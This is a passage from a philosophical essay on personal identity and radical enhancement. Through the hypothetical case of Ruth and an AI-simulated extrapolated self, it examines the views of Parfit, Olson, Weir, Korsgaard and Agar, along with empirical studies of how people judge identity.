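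He concludes that "Will that be me?" is an empty question in the middle of the range. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start one with the same name and rules. If no rule of the original club settles whether this is the same club, somebody who knows all about the members and their meetings isn't missing any fact. In the same way, if Ruth knew exactly which memories, traits and cells would survive the procedure, she would know everything about what was going to happen.

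People could still agree to draw a line. A court might rule that a patient who keeps fewer than 500 connections is legally a new person. But Parfit points out that an arbitrary line can't have rational or moral significance of its own. It would be silly for Ruth to welcome an operation that left her with 501 connections but dread, like death, one that left her with 499.

This also applies to his own threshold. If one step kept 49% of the connections instead of 51%, the chain would break, and the selves after that step would no longer be continuous with Ruth. Continuity seems firmer than connectedness because it has no degrees, but it depends on a threshold he chose.

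### Several selves at once

The AI system may also produce more than one extrapolated self. Suppose it scans Ruth and runs two full simulations of her, giving each different books and friends. One comes to want enhancement and the other refuses it. If any cause of psychological continuity will do, both are continuous with Ruth as she was when scanned. They can't both be Ruth, any more than the two people who woke up after fission could, and neither has a better claim than the other.

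The two simulations aren't continuous with each other either. Continuity is transitive as long as the chain runs in one direction through time. A chain that goes back from one simulation to Ruth and then forward to the other doesn't count.

The woman who went home after the scan is a third candidate, since she is also continuous with the earlier Ruth. If the simulations count as people, the no-branching clause implies that none of the three is the earlier Ruth, and that she ceased to exist when somebody started the software, even though her husband wouldn't notice any change. Williams objected to this sort of result. He held that whether a future person is Ruth should depend only on the relation between the two of them, and that something so important shouldn't depend on a trivial fact.

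Parfit agrees that the no-branching clause violates both requirements, and he argues that no plausible criterion of identity can meet them both. He thinks the relation that matters does meet them. He says of a person who divides that "Two does not equal zero," meaning that having two successors is not like having none. Likewise, the woman making tea has exactly the relation to the earlier Ruth that she would have had if nobody had run the software, so nothing worth caring about has been lost.

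An opponent can reply that identity includes something that Relation R lacks. Parfit states his view as a formula:

PI = R + U

Here PI is personal identity, and U is uniqueness, meaning that R holds between Ruth and only one future person. Perhaps R is worthless without U, just as a left shoe is not much use without the right one. If so, it would be rational to care about identity after all.

He answers that a second person's existence doesn't change the intrinsic nature of Ruth's relation to the first, and that this intrinsic nature must be what matters most. So R keeps most of its value without U. A determined opponent would deny that the relation's intrinsic nature must matter most, since many things matter because of what is true elsewhere, such as a world record, which is worth less once somebody else has beaten it.

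Parfit admits that division has drawbacks of this kind. The two people would both want to write the same book, and the woman he loves couldn't give each of them her undivided attention. Ruth's two successors would have much the same problem with one husband and one teaching job between them. These problems might make the two lives go less well. But the opponent needs to show that Ruth should regard those lives as little better than no life at all, and having to share a husband doesn't seem to show that.

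The philosopher David Lewis tried to avoid the conclusion by holding that if someone is going to divide, two people have been sharing the body all along. Parfit calls the proposal elegant and ingenious but thinks it stretches the idea of a person too far. In Ruth's case, it would mean that an AI could run a thousand full simulations next year and thereby make it true that many people had turned down the clinic this year.

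### A self who never lived

All this assumes that the simulations are people. The nearest case Parfit discusses is teletransportation. In his *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, a scanner on Earth destroys a traveller's brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell, and a machine on Mars builds a copy out of new matter. The copy seems to remember the traveller's life up to the moment he pressed the button to start the scan. If R can have any cause, it holds between the traveller and the copy. A full simulation of Ruth could be related to her in the same way, if a computer can have a mental life.

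Since Ruth survives the scan, her position is closer to a later part of the story, in which a new scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. He talks to his copy on Mars by video link, and the copy promises to look after his wife and children and finish his book. Parfit claims that even this is about as good as ordinary survival, because the two lives overlap so briefly. If the copy had already lived for forty years on its own, Parfit would consider this better than nothing, but not nearly as good as ordinary survival.

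An extrapolated Ruth who has spent fifty simulated years growing up is more like that older copy. She descends from the Ruth of the scan, but the Ruth who now reads the AI's report is on another branch. To think of the simulation's life as a continuation of her own, the actual Ruth has to trace her life back to the scan and then forward along the other branch. Parfit admits that thinking this way is psychologically difficult even when the overlap is short.

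If the AI only predicts what Ruth would want, without creating anyone who wants it, then there is no extrapolated self to remember her wedding or intend to teach her lessons. Relation R can't connect her to a self that never exists. Similarly, a doctor who predicts that a drug would make a patient delirious hasn't created a delirious patient. At most, the AI can say that if Ruth went through these ten steps, the self at the end would keep 11% of the connections to her present self. That may be true and useful, but the relation it describes is hypothetical.

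For Parfit, Relation R is also meant to determine whose future Ruth should care about in the way she cares about her own. If a simulation is a person who remembers being Ruth, Ruth might reasonably care whether it suffers or what happens when the computer is switched off. A prediction has no future to care about, so the number of connections measures only how similar the imagined judge would be to Ruth. But the enhanced successor would have a life if Ruth said yes, and Ruth can ask how much that life should matter to her.

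### Caring less about distant selves

Because connectedness fades even within one life, Parfit suggests speaking of successive selves. Someone could use "I" only for the parts of her life to which she now has the strongest connections. After a significant change in character, way of life or ideals, she might say, "It was not I who did that, but an earlier self." Parfit warns against taking this too literally, and compares it to the way historians speak of Anglo-Saxon, medieval and Tudor England, which are periods of one country. Successive selves likewise need not be separate people.

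This way of talking works best when there is a sharp break, which an afternoon at the clinic might provide. It works badly when the change comes in ten gentle steps, because any boundary between one self and the next would be arbitrary. Parfit recommends talking about degrees of connectedness instead in such cases.

He illustrates successive selves with a passage from Proust, whose narrator dreads a future without the people he loves, and dreads even more that he will one day not mind their absence. Ruth has a similar worry about her novels. If the clinic tells her that her successor won't miss them, it is describing what puts her off.

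Parfit also argues that it isn't irrational for a person to care less about a later self with whom she will be less connected. This conflicts with a common view of rational self-interest, on which she ought to care equally about every part of her future. Suppose Ruth faces a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years. For Parfit, her two reasons for special concern about her own future are connectedness and continuity, and she will have much less connectedness with the woman in forty years, so she may care less about that woman's pain. Time itself makes no difference on his view, and next month's pain should matter to her about as much as tomorrow's.

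Parfit grants the obvious reply, that all of Ruth's future is equally hers, but thinks it is trivial. In one sense, his distant cousins and even the birds outside his window are as much his relatives as his own children are, since they all share an ancestor with him, but that doesn't entitle the birds to an equal share of his estate.

Other philosophers think Parfit's view of identity should have a much more drastic effect. Richard Swinburne holds that mere continuity has no value in itself, so if there is nothing more to identity, people ought to be indifferent to whether they live or die. Parfit calls this sort of position the Extreme Claim. He prefers the moderate claim that Relation R does give people a reason for special concern, but he admits he has found no argument that refutes either. The Extreme Claim wouldn't help Ruth much, because it would remove her special reason to care about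 the teacher she will be next year as well as her enhanced successor.

The moderate view does help Ruth. The clinic's offer includes a very long life, and Parfit imagines people with everlasting bodies whose distinctive connections span only about five hundred years. If Ruth lived for a thousand years with a mind like theirs, Ruth today would have no such connections with the woman who enjoyed the last few centuries. She could reasonably give those centuries much less weight than the clinic does in its brochure.

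The value of a future self to Ruth depends partly on what she thinks of that self. Parfit says he could lose his laziness, his untidiness, his fear of flying, his nicotine addiction and all his memories of a wretched life, and count it as a gain. But suppose that only Wagner's music and the struggle for socialism give his life meaning, and he is about to fuse with a Conservative who hates Wagner. The result would be a tone-deaf floating voter, which he thinks might be nearly as bad as death. If Ruth's life gets its meaning from her classroom, her marriage and her novels, then being succeeded by someone bored by all of them could be about as bad for her. Perfect continuity wouldn't change that, because Ruth wants to keep particular attachments, and she could lose them all without any break in continuity.

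None of this establishes the refuser's first premise, that the self who wants enhancement is not Ruth. In many cases, "that wouldn't be me" and "that would be me, greatly changed" describe the same facts, and choosing the first description doesn't give Ruth an extra reason to refuse. If the procedure left her brain alive but broke every psychological connection, Parfit would prefer to call the result someone else, but he says that even then neither description would be a factual mistake. So Ruth can't appeal to a deep fact that makes her successor a different person.

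Ruth's reasons have to come from what the procedure would take away, and they concern how much to care about her successor. People can care very little about a distant cousin and still suspect that he is right about the family business. Even if Ruth may give little weight to her successor's pleasures, she would need a separate argument for giving little weight to her extrapolated self's opinion.

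## What other theories of identity and ordinary judgments say

Parfit allows that there may be no answer to whether Ruth would survive the procedure. Most of his rivals think there is one, but for several of them it depends on how the clinic goes about it. Suppose the clinic offers two methods. With the biological method, doctors use drugs, gene therapy and new nerve tissue to rebuild Ruth's brain while it goes on working inside her head. With the other, an upload, a machine scans her brain, destroying it in the process, and a computer then runs a much faster version of her mind. (Living tissue may never reach a thousand times its present speed, but that is the clinic's problem.)

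### The animal in the clinic

In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson defends the animalist view that people are biological organisms. When Ruth looks in a mirror, she sees an animal exactly her size that does everything she does. She appears to be that animal, and Olson accepts that she is. An animal can survive enormous changes to its mind, so the enhanced successor would be Ruth after the biological procedure, even if she remembered nothing of her marriage and found novels unbearable.

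After the upload, the successor in the computer would be someone else, even if it had all of Ruth's memories and affections. Olson argues that a material thing can replace all its parts over time, as living bodies do, but can't survive losing them all at once. To move a material thing, you have to move some of its matter. Nobody can send a dog by telegraph, however detailed the message, and he thinks the same is true of people. The scan might kill the animal or leave it unharmed, but it wouldn't turn the animal into information.

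So animalists may rank the two methods in the opposite order from people who think psychological continuity is enough for survival, whatever its cause. A faithful upload would preserve far more of Ruth's psychology than a biological procedure that wiped her memory, but only the biological procedure would keep the animal alive.

Olson also asks what would distinguish an uploaded person from a copy. In his example, the British and Austrian Wittgenstein Societies each have a scan of the philosopher's brain from shortly before his death. The British want a replica they can question about his work, so that they can spare the man himself. The Austrians want the real Wittgenstein back. But both societies would have to do the same thing with their scans. If running a scan were enough to bring Wittgenstein back, there would be no difference between him and a replica.

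Some enthusiasts for uploading reply that a person is a pattern, which could exist in two computers just as *Moby-Dick* exists in many printed copies. Olson answers that patterns can't change. If you rearrange a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs have a new pattern, but the square pattern hasn't become circular. Ruth changes when she falls asleep or learns things, so she can't be a pattern, though she may well have one. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) likewise argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, whereas the leading theories of identity treat it as a particular concrete thing.

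Olson thinks uploaders may do best to adopt a theory on which any objects from any times make up a further object. On that theory, something consists of Ruth until Tuesday and the clinic's computer afterwards. But that thing exists whether or not the clinic scans anybody, and so does one that consists of Ruth until Tuesday and her kettle afterwards. The existence of such things gives Ruth little reason to expect to wake up in a computer.

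If the AI system runs a full simulation to find out what Ruth would want, animalists will agree with her that the simulation isn't Ruth. But they would say the same of a simulation that refused enhancement and shared all her opinions. And if Ruth herself spent fifty years reading and thinking, on their view she would still be Ruth, even if she then chose enhancement. So animalism supports the refuser's first premise only because the simulation runs on a computer, which has no bearing on whether the advice is good.

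### A fact nobody can check

Joseph Butler held the further-fact view in the eighteenth century, and Richard Swinburne holds it today. On this view, Ruth's identity is all or nothing, and both men accept that this requires an indivisible soul. Ruth could in principle survive any transformation, including the upload, or cease to exist during a mild one while somebody with her memories went home to her husband. All the physical and psychological facts together wouldn't settle which had happened.

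Some transhumanists, who hope to use technology to go beyond human limits, expect a superintelligent AI to work out which procedures preserve identity. Weir replies that more computing power wouldn't help, because we lack data about the movements of souls. So an AI could predict Ruth's extrapolated wish perfectly and still not know whether the self who had that wish was Ruth. Religious believers, as Weir points out, can rely on God to get them safely to the next world, but the clinic can't promise anything comparable.

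Weir concludes that anyone who holds the further-fact view and wants to be confident of surviving should keep an enhancement as moderate as possible. This gives some support to the biological method. Ruth's brain has changed a little every day of her life, and everyone assumes she has survived so far. Nobody has similar grounds for thinking a soul would follow a scan into a computer. But a rebuilt brain would also differ greatly from her brain at any earlier time, so the support is weak.

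### Ruth's story and who writes it

Narrative theorists agree with Parfit that a person needs psychological connections to her past, but they don't think these are enough. Turner and Schneider (2020) explain in *Could You Merge With AI?* that, on this view, she must also have a story that orders her life and brings out what mattered in it. Marya Schechtman, one of the view's main defenders, thinks even a person's experience essentially takes place over time, so no series of momentary snapshots could capture it.

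The choice between biology and software matters less here. The enhanced successor would have to be able to make sense of the classroom, the refusal and the change of mind as parts of one life. Turner and Schneider think it may be possible to design a brain chip that preserves this structure. A successor with flawless memory might still fail the test if she could recite Ruth's reasons for loving her job but they meant nothing to her.

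Turner and Schneider also discuss lifelogs, which are records from wearable cameras that software can edit into a story of someone's life. They suggest that a person who relies on one may end up with a biography in place of her autobiography. The prediction about Ruth raises a similar problem, because it is a system's account of how she would come to want enhancement, not her own. Even if every step in it is plausible, it becomes part of her own story only if she can see herself in it, and so far she can't.

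David DeGrazia separates questions about a person's story from questions about her survival. Wilson's *Enhancement and Identity* cites him for the claim that changes in someone's self-concept after enhancement have nothing to do with whether she still exists. So Ruth's failure to recognize the successor's life as her own may be a good reason to refuse, but it doesn't make the successor a different person.

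Christine Korsgaard starts from action in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, where she asks what makes someone one person even at a single moment. She mentions a man whose brain had been split, so the two halves lacked their usual connection. One of his hands once tried to shove his wife away while the other tried to hug her. He had only one body to act with, so the conflict between the two halves had to be settled somehow. Other people also have to settle conflicts between their desires, and when they deliberate, they think of themselves as choosing between those desires rather than waiting to see which is strongest.

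Korsgaard extends this argument to identity over time. Careers, friendships and marriages take years, so a person who pursues them has to identify with her future to be what she is now. Korsgaard reverses the usual explanation: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." She thinks this requires no deep fact about souls or brains, just as citizens can form a state by agreeing on how to make decisions.

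This lets Korsgaard weight the connections that Parfit only counts. A belief Ruth has examined and endorsed ties her to her past more closely than one she picked up as a child and never thought about. Change doesn't threaten identity if the person brings it about herself. Korsgaard says that someone who sincerely wanted to be braver would still be the author of the change if she took a drug for cowardice instead of practising courage. She thinks philosophers' stories about mad surgeons seem to involve a loss of identity largely because the surgeon makes the decisions.

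By this standard, the enhanced successor could be Ruth, however different, if Ruth had agreed to the biological procedure. If the clinic performed it against her will, that would break the continuity that matters. Korsgaard's view doesn't rule out uploading, because she ties persons to human bodies only as long as technology stays as it is. Thomas Nagel imagined a "series-person", whose society rebuilds each member from new matter every year after the age of thirty. Korsgaard accepts this case because such a person could still carry out plans and keep up relationships. An upload that took over Ruth's marriage and her Year 9 class might be Ruth for the same reason. A simulation running alongside Ruth would not be her, because the two would not share a life.

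Korsgaard probably gives Ruth the best case for saying that the extrapolated self isn't her. The AI, rather than Ruth, chose the changes that produced that self. But this argument wouldn't apply to a procedure that asked Ruth to approve each step. Korsgaard also admits that it can be hard to tell changing from being changed, as when somebody becomes very different after a tragedy. Ruth would have the same difficulty with a change of mind that followed fifty years of well-chosen reading.

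### Weir's dilemma

Weir uses two of these theories to argue against the more ambitious transhumanists, who want to replace the nervous system with artificial parts to escape death and enjoy a far better life. Weir argues that this makes sense only on the non-reductive view, which treats identity as a further fact, because otherwise it would not matter so much whether you or someone very like you woke up afterwards. But when transhumanists explain why they expect to wake up, they usually say that a person is a pattern of memories, values and dispositions, and that the pattern will survive. That is a reductive view. Weir calls this combination "a kind of philosophical bait-and-switch" because the two views are incompatible.

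One of several responses Weir considers is to keep the reductive view and insist that survival still matters. The philosopher Ernest Sosa imagines someone who loves cubes and then discovers that cubes are just six-sided solids with square faces. He says she should keep loving cubes and start valuing six-sided solids with square faces. Likewise, people who learn that survival is only non-branching continuity should start valuing that continuity. Weir answers with the example of someone who treasures amethyst because she believes it magically prevents drunkenness. When she learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, she has good reason to reconsider how much she values it.

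Which comparison fits depends on why people care about surviving. If Ruth wants to see next summer because she believes that some indivisible part of her will be there to see it, she is like the owner of the amethyst. If she wants to see it but has never had a theory about what that involves, she seems closer to the lover of cubes.

Mark Johnston's compromise is that identity matters in ordinary life, but people may reasonably extend their self-concern to successors who aren't them in bizarre cases such as double uploading. Weir points out that transhumanists are planning exactly such cases. He also considers David Lewis's proposal that two people share a body before it divides. Suppose a clinic uploads someone to two computers and one computer is later destroyed. Lewis has to say that one of the two people has ceased to exist, even though somebody psychologically continuous with him carries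 on in the other computer. So wanting continuity is still different from wanting to survive, as Lewis conceded to Parfit.

Another response is to accept the further-fact view but argue that uploading would still preserve the person. David Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a brain with silicon circuits, one per cent at a time. If losing the first one per cent killed you, the everyday death of neurons might be killing you too. Chalmers reasons that each later step is much like the first, so you would survive them all. Weir replies that he could probably survive having one per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but that it wouldn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Silicon circuits, unlike Lego, would perform the neurons' functions, but Chalmers can't assume that this preserves identity, because that is what he set out to prove. He also acknowledges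 an opposing argument that a digital copy made while you were still alive wouldn't be you, and it is hard to see how killing you would turn it into you.

Transhumanists could also stop promising survival. Nick Bostrom suggests that people might be satisfied if some parts of themselves survived and flourished, even if they no longer counted as the same person. In *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022), Olson similarly asks whether uploading could serve our interests just as well even if it didn't move us into a computer. Weir doubts that many people would find this attractive, and says he would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles. He adds that anyone who values psychological continuity for its own sake has a reason to prefer enhancements that change as little as possible.

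The argument seems weakest when it compares an enhanced future with the kind of survival people thought they had. If the reductive view is true, nobody survives in that deeper sense, even from one day to the next, so Ruth's ordinary future loses as much of its special importance as the enhanced one does. The enhanced future is still worse if it contains fewer connections, but only by degree. Someone who values more than continuity could reasonably accept fewer connections in exchange for more knowledge or a longer life.

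The other half of the dilemma is more convincing, at least for Ruth. If identity is a further fact, uploading is a gamble at unknown odds. A woman with a week to live might think she had little to lose, but Ruth is 45 and healthy, and could lose forty years. Weir sets aside milder forms of transhumanism, however, and his dilemma is much weaker against a biological procedure that leaves Ruth's own brain in place.

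It also gives Ruth a good question to ask about the prediction. If her extrapolated self wants the upload so that Ruth can live for a thousand years, why does she think Ruth would be the one living them? She should have noticed this difficulty in fifty years of thinking. If she instead wants the upload because the world would be better with such a mind in it, that may be an excellent reason, but it is no longer obvious that what she wants would benefit Ruth.

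Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility" about all this. They imagine a Center for Mind Design in 2045, where customers can buy an enhancement called Merge that gradually transfers all their mental functions to the cloud over five years. A customer who loses an essential property along the way has, in effect, paid for her own death. Nor could an experiment tell her beforehand, because a perfect copy would have her memories and would sincerely say that it was her. (Schneider thinks consciousness may be easier to test, since a patient with a chip in place of some brain tissue could report that part of her experience had gone missing.)

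They would therefore require the clinic to tell customers about the dispute over identity, much as drug companies must disclose medical risks, perhaps with counselling like that offered by hospitals for genetic tests. They also provisionally advise people to choose biological enhancements over ones that replace brain tissue. That is sound advice for someone who thinks animalism has a fair chance of being true. It is less reassuring on a psychological view because, as they recognize, drastic changes to memory or personality could break psychological continuity even in a living brain. Humility also counts against part of Ruth's argument. If nobody knows which theory is right, she can reasonably refuse to risk her life on one, but she can't flatly assert that the extrapolated self is somebody else.

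### Asking people who aren't philosophers

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, ran five studies to find out which parts of the mind people think matter most to identity. In the first, 148 Americans read about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident. In some versions Jim wakes up unchanged. In others he has lost his ability to recognize objects, his desires, his memories of his own life or his moral conscience. Participants rated how much they agreed that the patient was "still Jim", from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement), with 4 as neutral. The average was 2.3 if nothing had changed, 2.7 if he couldn't recognize objects, 3.7 if he had lost either his desires or his memories, and 4.8 if he had lost his conscience. On average, then, people disagreed only when he had lost his conscience.

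Next, 209 people considered pills that would each permanently remove one trait, and rated how much each pill would change someone, from 0% ("the same person as before") to 100% ("completely different now"). Moral traits averaged 60.7%, personality traits 51.8%, desires and preferences 40.4%, memories 39.2% and perception 37.7%. Losing the enjoyment of rock music scored 29.3%, so these participants might have thought Ruth's future boredom with novels would change her less than she thinks it would. But losing the ability to recognize loved ones scored 69.0%, compared with 18.9% for celebrities. The type of mental ability apparently mattered less to people than its role in relationships.

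Two other studies used supernatural stories. When 318 people imagined a soul moving into a new body, they expected moral traits to go with it more than memories, and memories much more than bodily traits. Another 118 people chose which of two traits was likelier to survive reincarnation. They picked honesty 89.0% of the times it was offered and being smart 38.1% of the times it was offered.

The last study comes closest to Ruth's situation. Strohminger and Nichols asked 79 people to imagine meeting a friend after forty years and to rate how much various changes would affect his "true self". Cruelty scored 70.6%, compared with 39.2% for better planning, 38.1% for more vivid memory of experiences, and 32.2% for better multitasking. These improvements are mild versions of what the clinic sells, and people thought they mattered much less than a decline in character. But nobody rated a thousandfold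 increase in intelligence, which might well affect everything else on the list.

Strohminger and Nichols also cite a 2008 study by Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, which found that people are reluctant to take drugs to enhance traits they consider fundamental to the self. Empathy and kindness ranked highest among these traits. People may be protecting their identity, or they may just think they are kind enough already. In either case, a clinic that sold only improvements to speed and memory would be offering changes that people are less reluctant to make.

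The direction of a moral change also seems to affect judgments of identity. In a 2015 experiment, Tobia gave participants a story about Phineas, a railroad worker who survives an iron spike through the head. In one version he changes from kind to cruel, and in the other from cruel to kind. One character, Art, thinks Phineas has changed but is still the same person. Another, Bart, thinks Phineas no longer exists and the man after the accident is someone else. Participants agreed with Bart more when Phineas had become cruel. Strohminger and her co-authors (2017) review evidence that people in different cultures tend to see the true self as morally good. This may help explain Tobia's result, since someone who becomes kinder can then seem to have become more himself.

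Other studies complicate the pattern. According to *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of one team's research, Prinz and Nichols found in 2016 that moral change, whether for better or worse, disrupted identity judgments more than memory loss or altered agency did. People with more psychopathic traits gave morality less extra weight, and some gave it no extra weight. So if Ruth's successor became much kinder, some people might see her as more truly Ruth and others as less so.

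The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that such studies may not be about numerical identity. When people say that somebody is "not the same person", they may mean only that he is now very different. Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, tested this by repeating Tobia's experiment with extra questions. They recruited 301 people online and analysed the answers of 268, after excluding those who counted three or more people in a story that could contain only one or two.

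They found Tobia's effect again. On a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Art) to 7 (strong agreement with Bart), the average was 3.32 when Phineas became cruel and 2.65 when he became kind. (They give Tobia's averages as 3.26 and 2.61, but seem to have swapped the labels.) But the direction of the change made no difference when they asked how many people the story described, apart from Art, Bart and the doctors. Among participants who read about a man becoming cruel, 92.0% answered one, as did 93.1% of those who read about a man becoming kind. Participants also agreed strongly that the man after the accident had originally had the opposite character. Even the averages for Art and Bart were on Art's side of the midpoint. A second study, with 183 people and a version of Jim's transplant, also supported the objection.

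The soul and reincarnation studies told participants that the soul or true self had carried over, and asked only which traits would come with it. Defenders of the earlier work could point out that these studies never asked whether anyone was the same person. But the studies show what people expect a person to keep, which isn't necessarily what she must keep to exist. Two of the original researchers have since treated the meaning of the answers as an open question. INCET's *New paper co-authored by Vilius Dranseika*, a notice from a Polish ethics centre, describes a task that Dranseika, Nichols and Strohminger developed in Lithuanian because the language, unlike English, distinguishes numerical from qualitative identity.

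Wilson thinks the confusion is informative. Memories of our own lives contribute both to our picture of who we are and to our sense of having existed all along, so it is natural to confuse the two when thinking about enhancement. Ruth could easily do this, and feel that she is facing something like death when she is foreseeing a successor she wouldn't recognize.

The experiments can't establish which theory of identity is true. Even if every participant agreed, that wouldn't settle whether Ruth is an animal or has a soul. The results do suggest how other people would understand "that wouldn't be me". If responses to the Phineas case are any guide, most people would think Ruth was still the same woman after the clinic's procedure, at least if she had the biological one, and would take her to mean that she had changed beyond recognition. They would be more inclined to agree with her if the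 procedure had made her cold towards her husband and her pupils than if it had only made her very quick at marking. The clinic has told Ruth a great deal about speed and memory, but not whether she would still care about her husband and her pupils.

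## How radical enhancement could cut the tie of memory and value

Agar (2013) argues in the fourth chapter of *Truly Human Enhancement* that a radically enhanced person might let go of her old life even if she could still look up every fact about it. This gives Ruth a reason to doubt that the clinic's memory upgrade would help her keep caring about her husband and her pupils, even if the clinic promised that she would never forget a day with them.

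### Why a better memory might not help

Agar's argument is about autobiographical memory, the memory of events in one's own life. He works with psychological accounts of identity, on which such memories do much to tie a person to her past. As Danaher explains in his summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Agar then draws on modern theories of memory. On these theories, the brain keeps schemata, outlines of the most important information, rather than video-like recordings, and fills them in again whenever the person remembers. To do this it needs skills and background knowledge, and it may also need the interests that made the event matter. Suppose Ruth remembers the afternoon when her weakest pupil finally understood a poem. She may have kept only a face and a sentence, and she rebuilds the rest from what she knows about poems and teenagers.

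Agar's example of this process failing is Ronald Reagan, who had Alzheimer's disease and reportedly forgot in his last years that he had been president. Agar suspects that the disease left some of the schemata from Reagan's presidency intact, and thinks it more likely that Reagan had lost much of the background knowledge he needed to rebuild the memories. This is speculation about one case, but it shows how someone could lose a memory without losing the record of it.

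Agar worries that Ruth's successor would have plenty of knowledge but lack the interest. Danaher illustrates this with a 120-kilometre bike ride he had taken that morning. To him it was a real achievement, but a radically enhanced Danaher would find it easy and not worth remembering. Ordinary people already treat the mundane details of their lives this way.

Agar takes a longer example from Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*. Anaplian comes from a world with roughly sixteenth-century technology and culture. A series of radical enhancements makes her much stronger and faster, and lets her sense radio waves, operate machines by thought, and switch pain and fatigue on and off. Afterwards she cares less and less about who she used to be. But her people were backward and patriarchal, so she might have felt the same if she had just moved away. Agar replies that radical enhancement would tend to produce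 this detachment even in someone from a better society. That may be true, but a novel isn't evidence for it, and Anaplian had reasons for detachment that Ruth doesn't have.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Autobiographical memories are integral to a person's identity.
2. To rebuild them, she relies on her present knowledge, skills and interests.
3. Radical enhancement could change these so much that she can't rebuild the memories, or doesn't care to.
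4. So radical enhancement could undermine her identity.

Danaher stresses that Agar is pointing to a risk that it would be wise to avoid, not trying to state a necessary condition of identity and prove that enhancement violates it. It is less clear how big Agar thinks the risk is. McBain (2014), in *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"*, quotes him as saying that radical enhancement is "likely to end the existence of its human subjects", which goes well beyond a possibility. Neither Agar nor the clinic has a way to measure the probability.

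Agar means his argument to work for both metaphysical identity (sameness) and evaluative identity, but it is less convincing for the first.

 

Reagan couldn't remember his presidency, whereas Ruth's successor could remember Ruth's marriage if she cared to. A woman who is asleep or busy still counts as remembering her wedding, because she could call it to mind. By that standard the successor remembers the marriage too, and her lack of interest doesn't break any of the links that Parfit counts. It would threaten sameness only if she became unable to remember, as she might after neglecting the memory for long enough. But neglect might not have that effect on a mind with an enormous memory. People may forget dull lunches partly because remembering them all would take too much effort, and such a mind could remember them easily.

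The argument is stronger if identity means whatever makes continued existence worthwhile. Ruth wants a future partly because she expects to go on caring about her marriage. If her successor remembers the marriage perfectly but cares about it no more than Ruth cares about an old lunch, Ruth won't get much of what she wanted.

Agar adds that people care more about their future than their past. Before the procedure, Ruth has a strong interest in keeping her memories, values and beliefs. Her successor, who would have to maintain these connections, will be looking ahead to her own future, and Agar expects her to have "a weaker interest in maintaining those particular connections". Even without the procedure, though, Ruth at 60 will care more about her future than about her life at 45, and people don't normally think this threatens her identity. The bias towards the future is a danger only if the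 successor's values have changed as well.

Danaher compares the situation to a game that a potential smoker plays against her future self. Starting to smoke is worth 1 to her now, and not starting is worth 0. In the long run, she gets −1 if her future self smokes and 1 if her future self doesn't. The future self is addicted and has the opposite preferences, valuing smoking at 1 and going without at −1. If the present self starts, her total is 1 − 1 = 0, and if she never starts, it is 0 + 1 = 1. She can't rely on her future self to quit for her sake, so she should avoid starting or find a way to limit that self's options. Ruth's refusal is like the decision not to start smoking.

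But the same numbers could describe someone who hates exercise and would love it after a year of training. They show that the two selves disagree, but not which has better judgment. Most people side with the present self about smoking because they know what nicotine does, and nobody knows anything comparable about the clinic's procedure.

### What Ruth would stop valuing

Agar's second argument doesn't depend on memory. Ruth's successor might remember the novels perfectly and find them worthless. Agar calls radical enhancement a transformative change. McBain explains this as a change in someone's mental or physical characteristics that causes and justifies a significant shift in how she evaluates many of her experiences, beliefs and achievements. Some of these changes are "rationally irreversible", because afterwards the person may be unable to see that she made a mistake.

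Agar's favourite example is the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace humans with "pod people". The pod people have no troublesome emotions, are pleased about it, and want everyone else to join them. Agar says being a pod person isn't objectively bad, but it would still be a mistake for a human to become one, even if she knew how satisfied she would be afterwards.

Agar thinks much of what people value depends on human abilities. Chess can bring prize money, an external good, but it also has internal goods that come only from playing it. According to Agar, an activity's internal goods increase as enhancement improves our abilities, up to a point, and then decline. Part of his explanation is that we understand other people's achievements by simulating them. Someone who has kicked a ball can imagine a little of what Lionel Messi experiences, but not what McBain's "Super-Robo-Messi"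 would experience. Similarly, Ruth is proud of getting a difficult class through its exams. A successor who could teach the whole syllabus in an afternoon might have no comparable achievement to be proud of.

In his letter to Danaher, Agar applies this to reading and to love. We care about Jane Austen's fiction because of what it tells us about human beings, and about the distinctively human ways in which we relate to the people closest to us. He sees "nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman", or about being a chimpanzee, but he thinks his own values would make it imprudent for him to become either. So Ruth can refuse because her successor's life would be worse by the standards she has now, without claiming that it would be objectively worse.

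Agar often writes as if those standards belonged to the human species. Blackford doubts that humans share enough values to support this, beyond a vague minimum, and he points out that human values might include a wish to escape human limits. Davies (2016), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, thinks Agar doesn't need to appeal to the species at all. A young radical who dreads becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father has a reason to prevent the change, even though ruthless capitalism is human. On Davies's version, the strength of that reason depends on how important the value is to the person who holds it. This makes Ruth's position easier to defend, because she no longer has to claim that people who find Austen tedious share her values.

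Davies connects Agar's view to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a "conservative bias" in favour of valuable things that already exist. Cohen thought that someone who could destroy a beautiful statue to make a better one would have some reason not to. The idea is most convincing for relationships. Someone who replaced friends whenever slightly better ones came along wouldn't really be a friend. Similarly, Ruth wouldn't leave her husband just because she had met someone slightly funnier, since part of what she values is the history she shares with this particular man.

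Whether the procedure would destroy that relationship is partly an empirical question, and Davies thinks Agar is too pessimistic. If only one partner is enhanced, Agar expects the couple's shared interests to become too simple for her and their relationship to resemble one between an adult and a child. If both are enhanced, he expects their interests to diverge. Davies sees no particular reason to expect them to diverge. A music lover might give up Bach for music too complex for anyone now to imagine, but she would probably still love music, and so might her husband. Even an unequal couple could share food, sex, travel and conversation, provided the enhanced partner had somewhere else to use her intelligence.

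Davies also mentions couples in which one partner has progressive dementia. Their relationships change greatly but can keep their value. He admits that the comparison has limits. The partner with dementia needs care and is less aware of the gap between them, while Ruth's husband would know exactly how much slower he was. The gap after radical enhancement might also be far wider.

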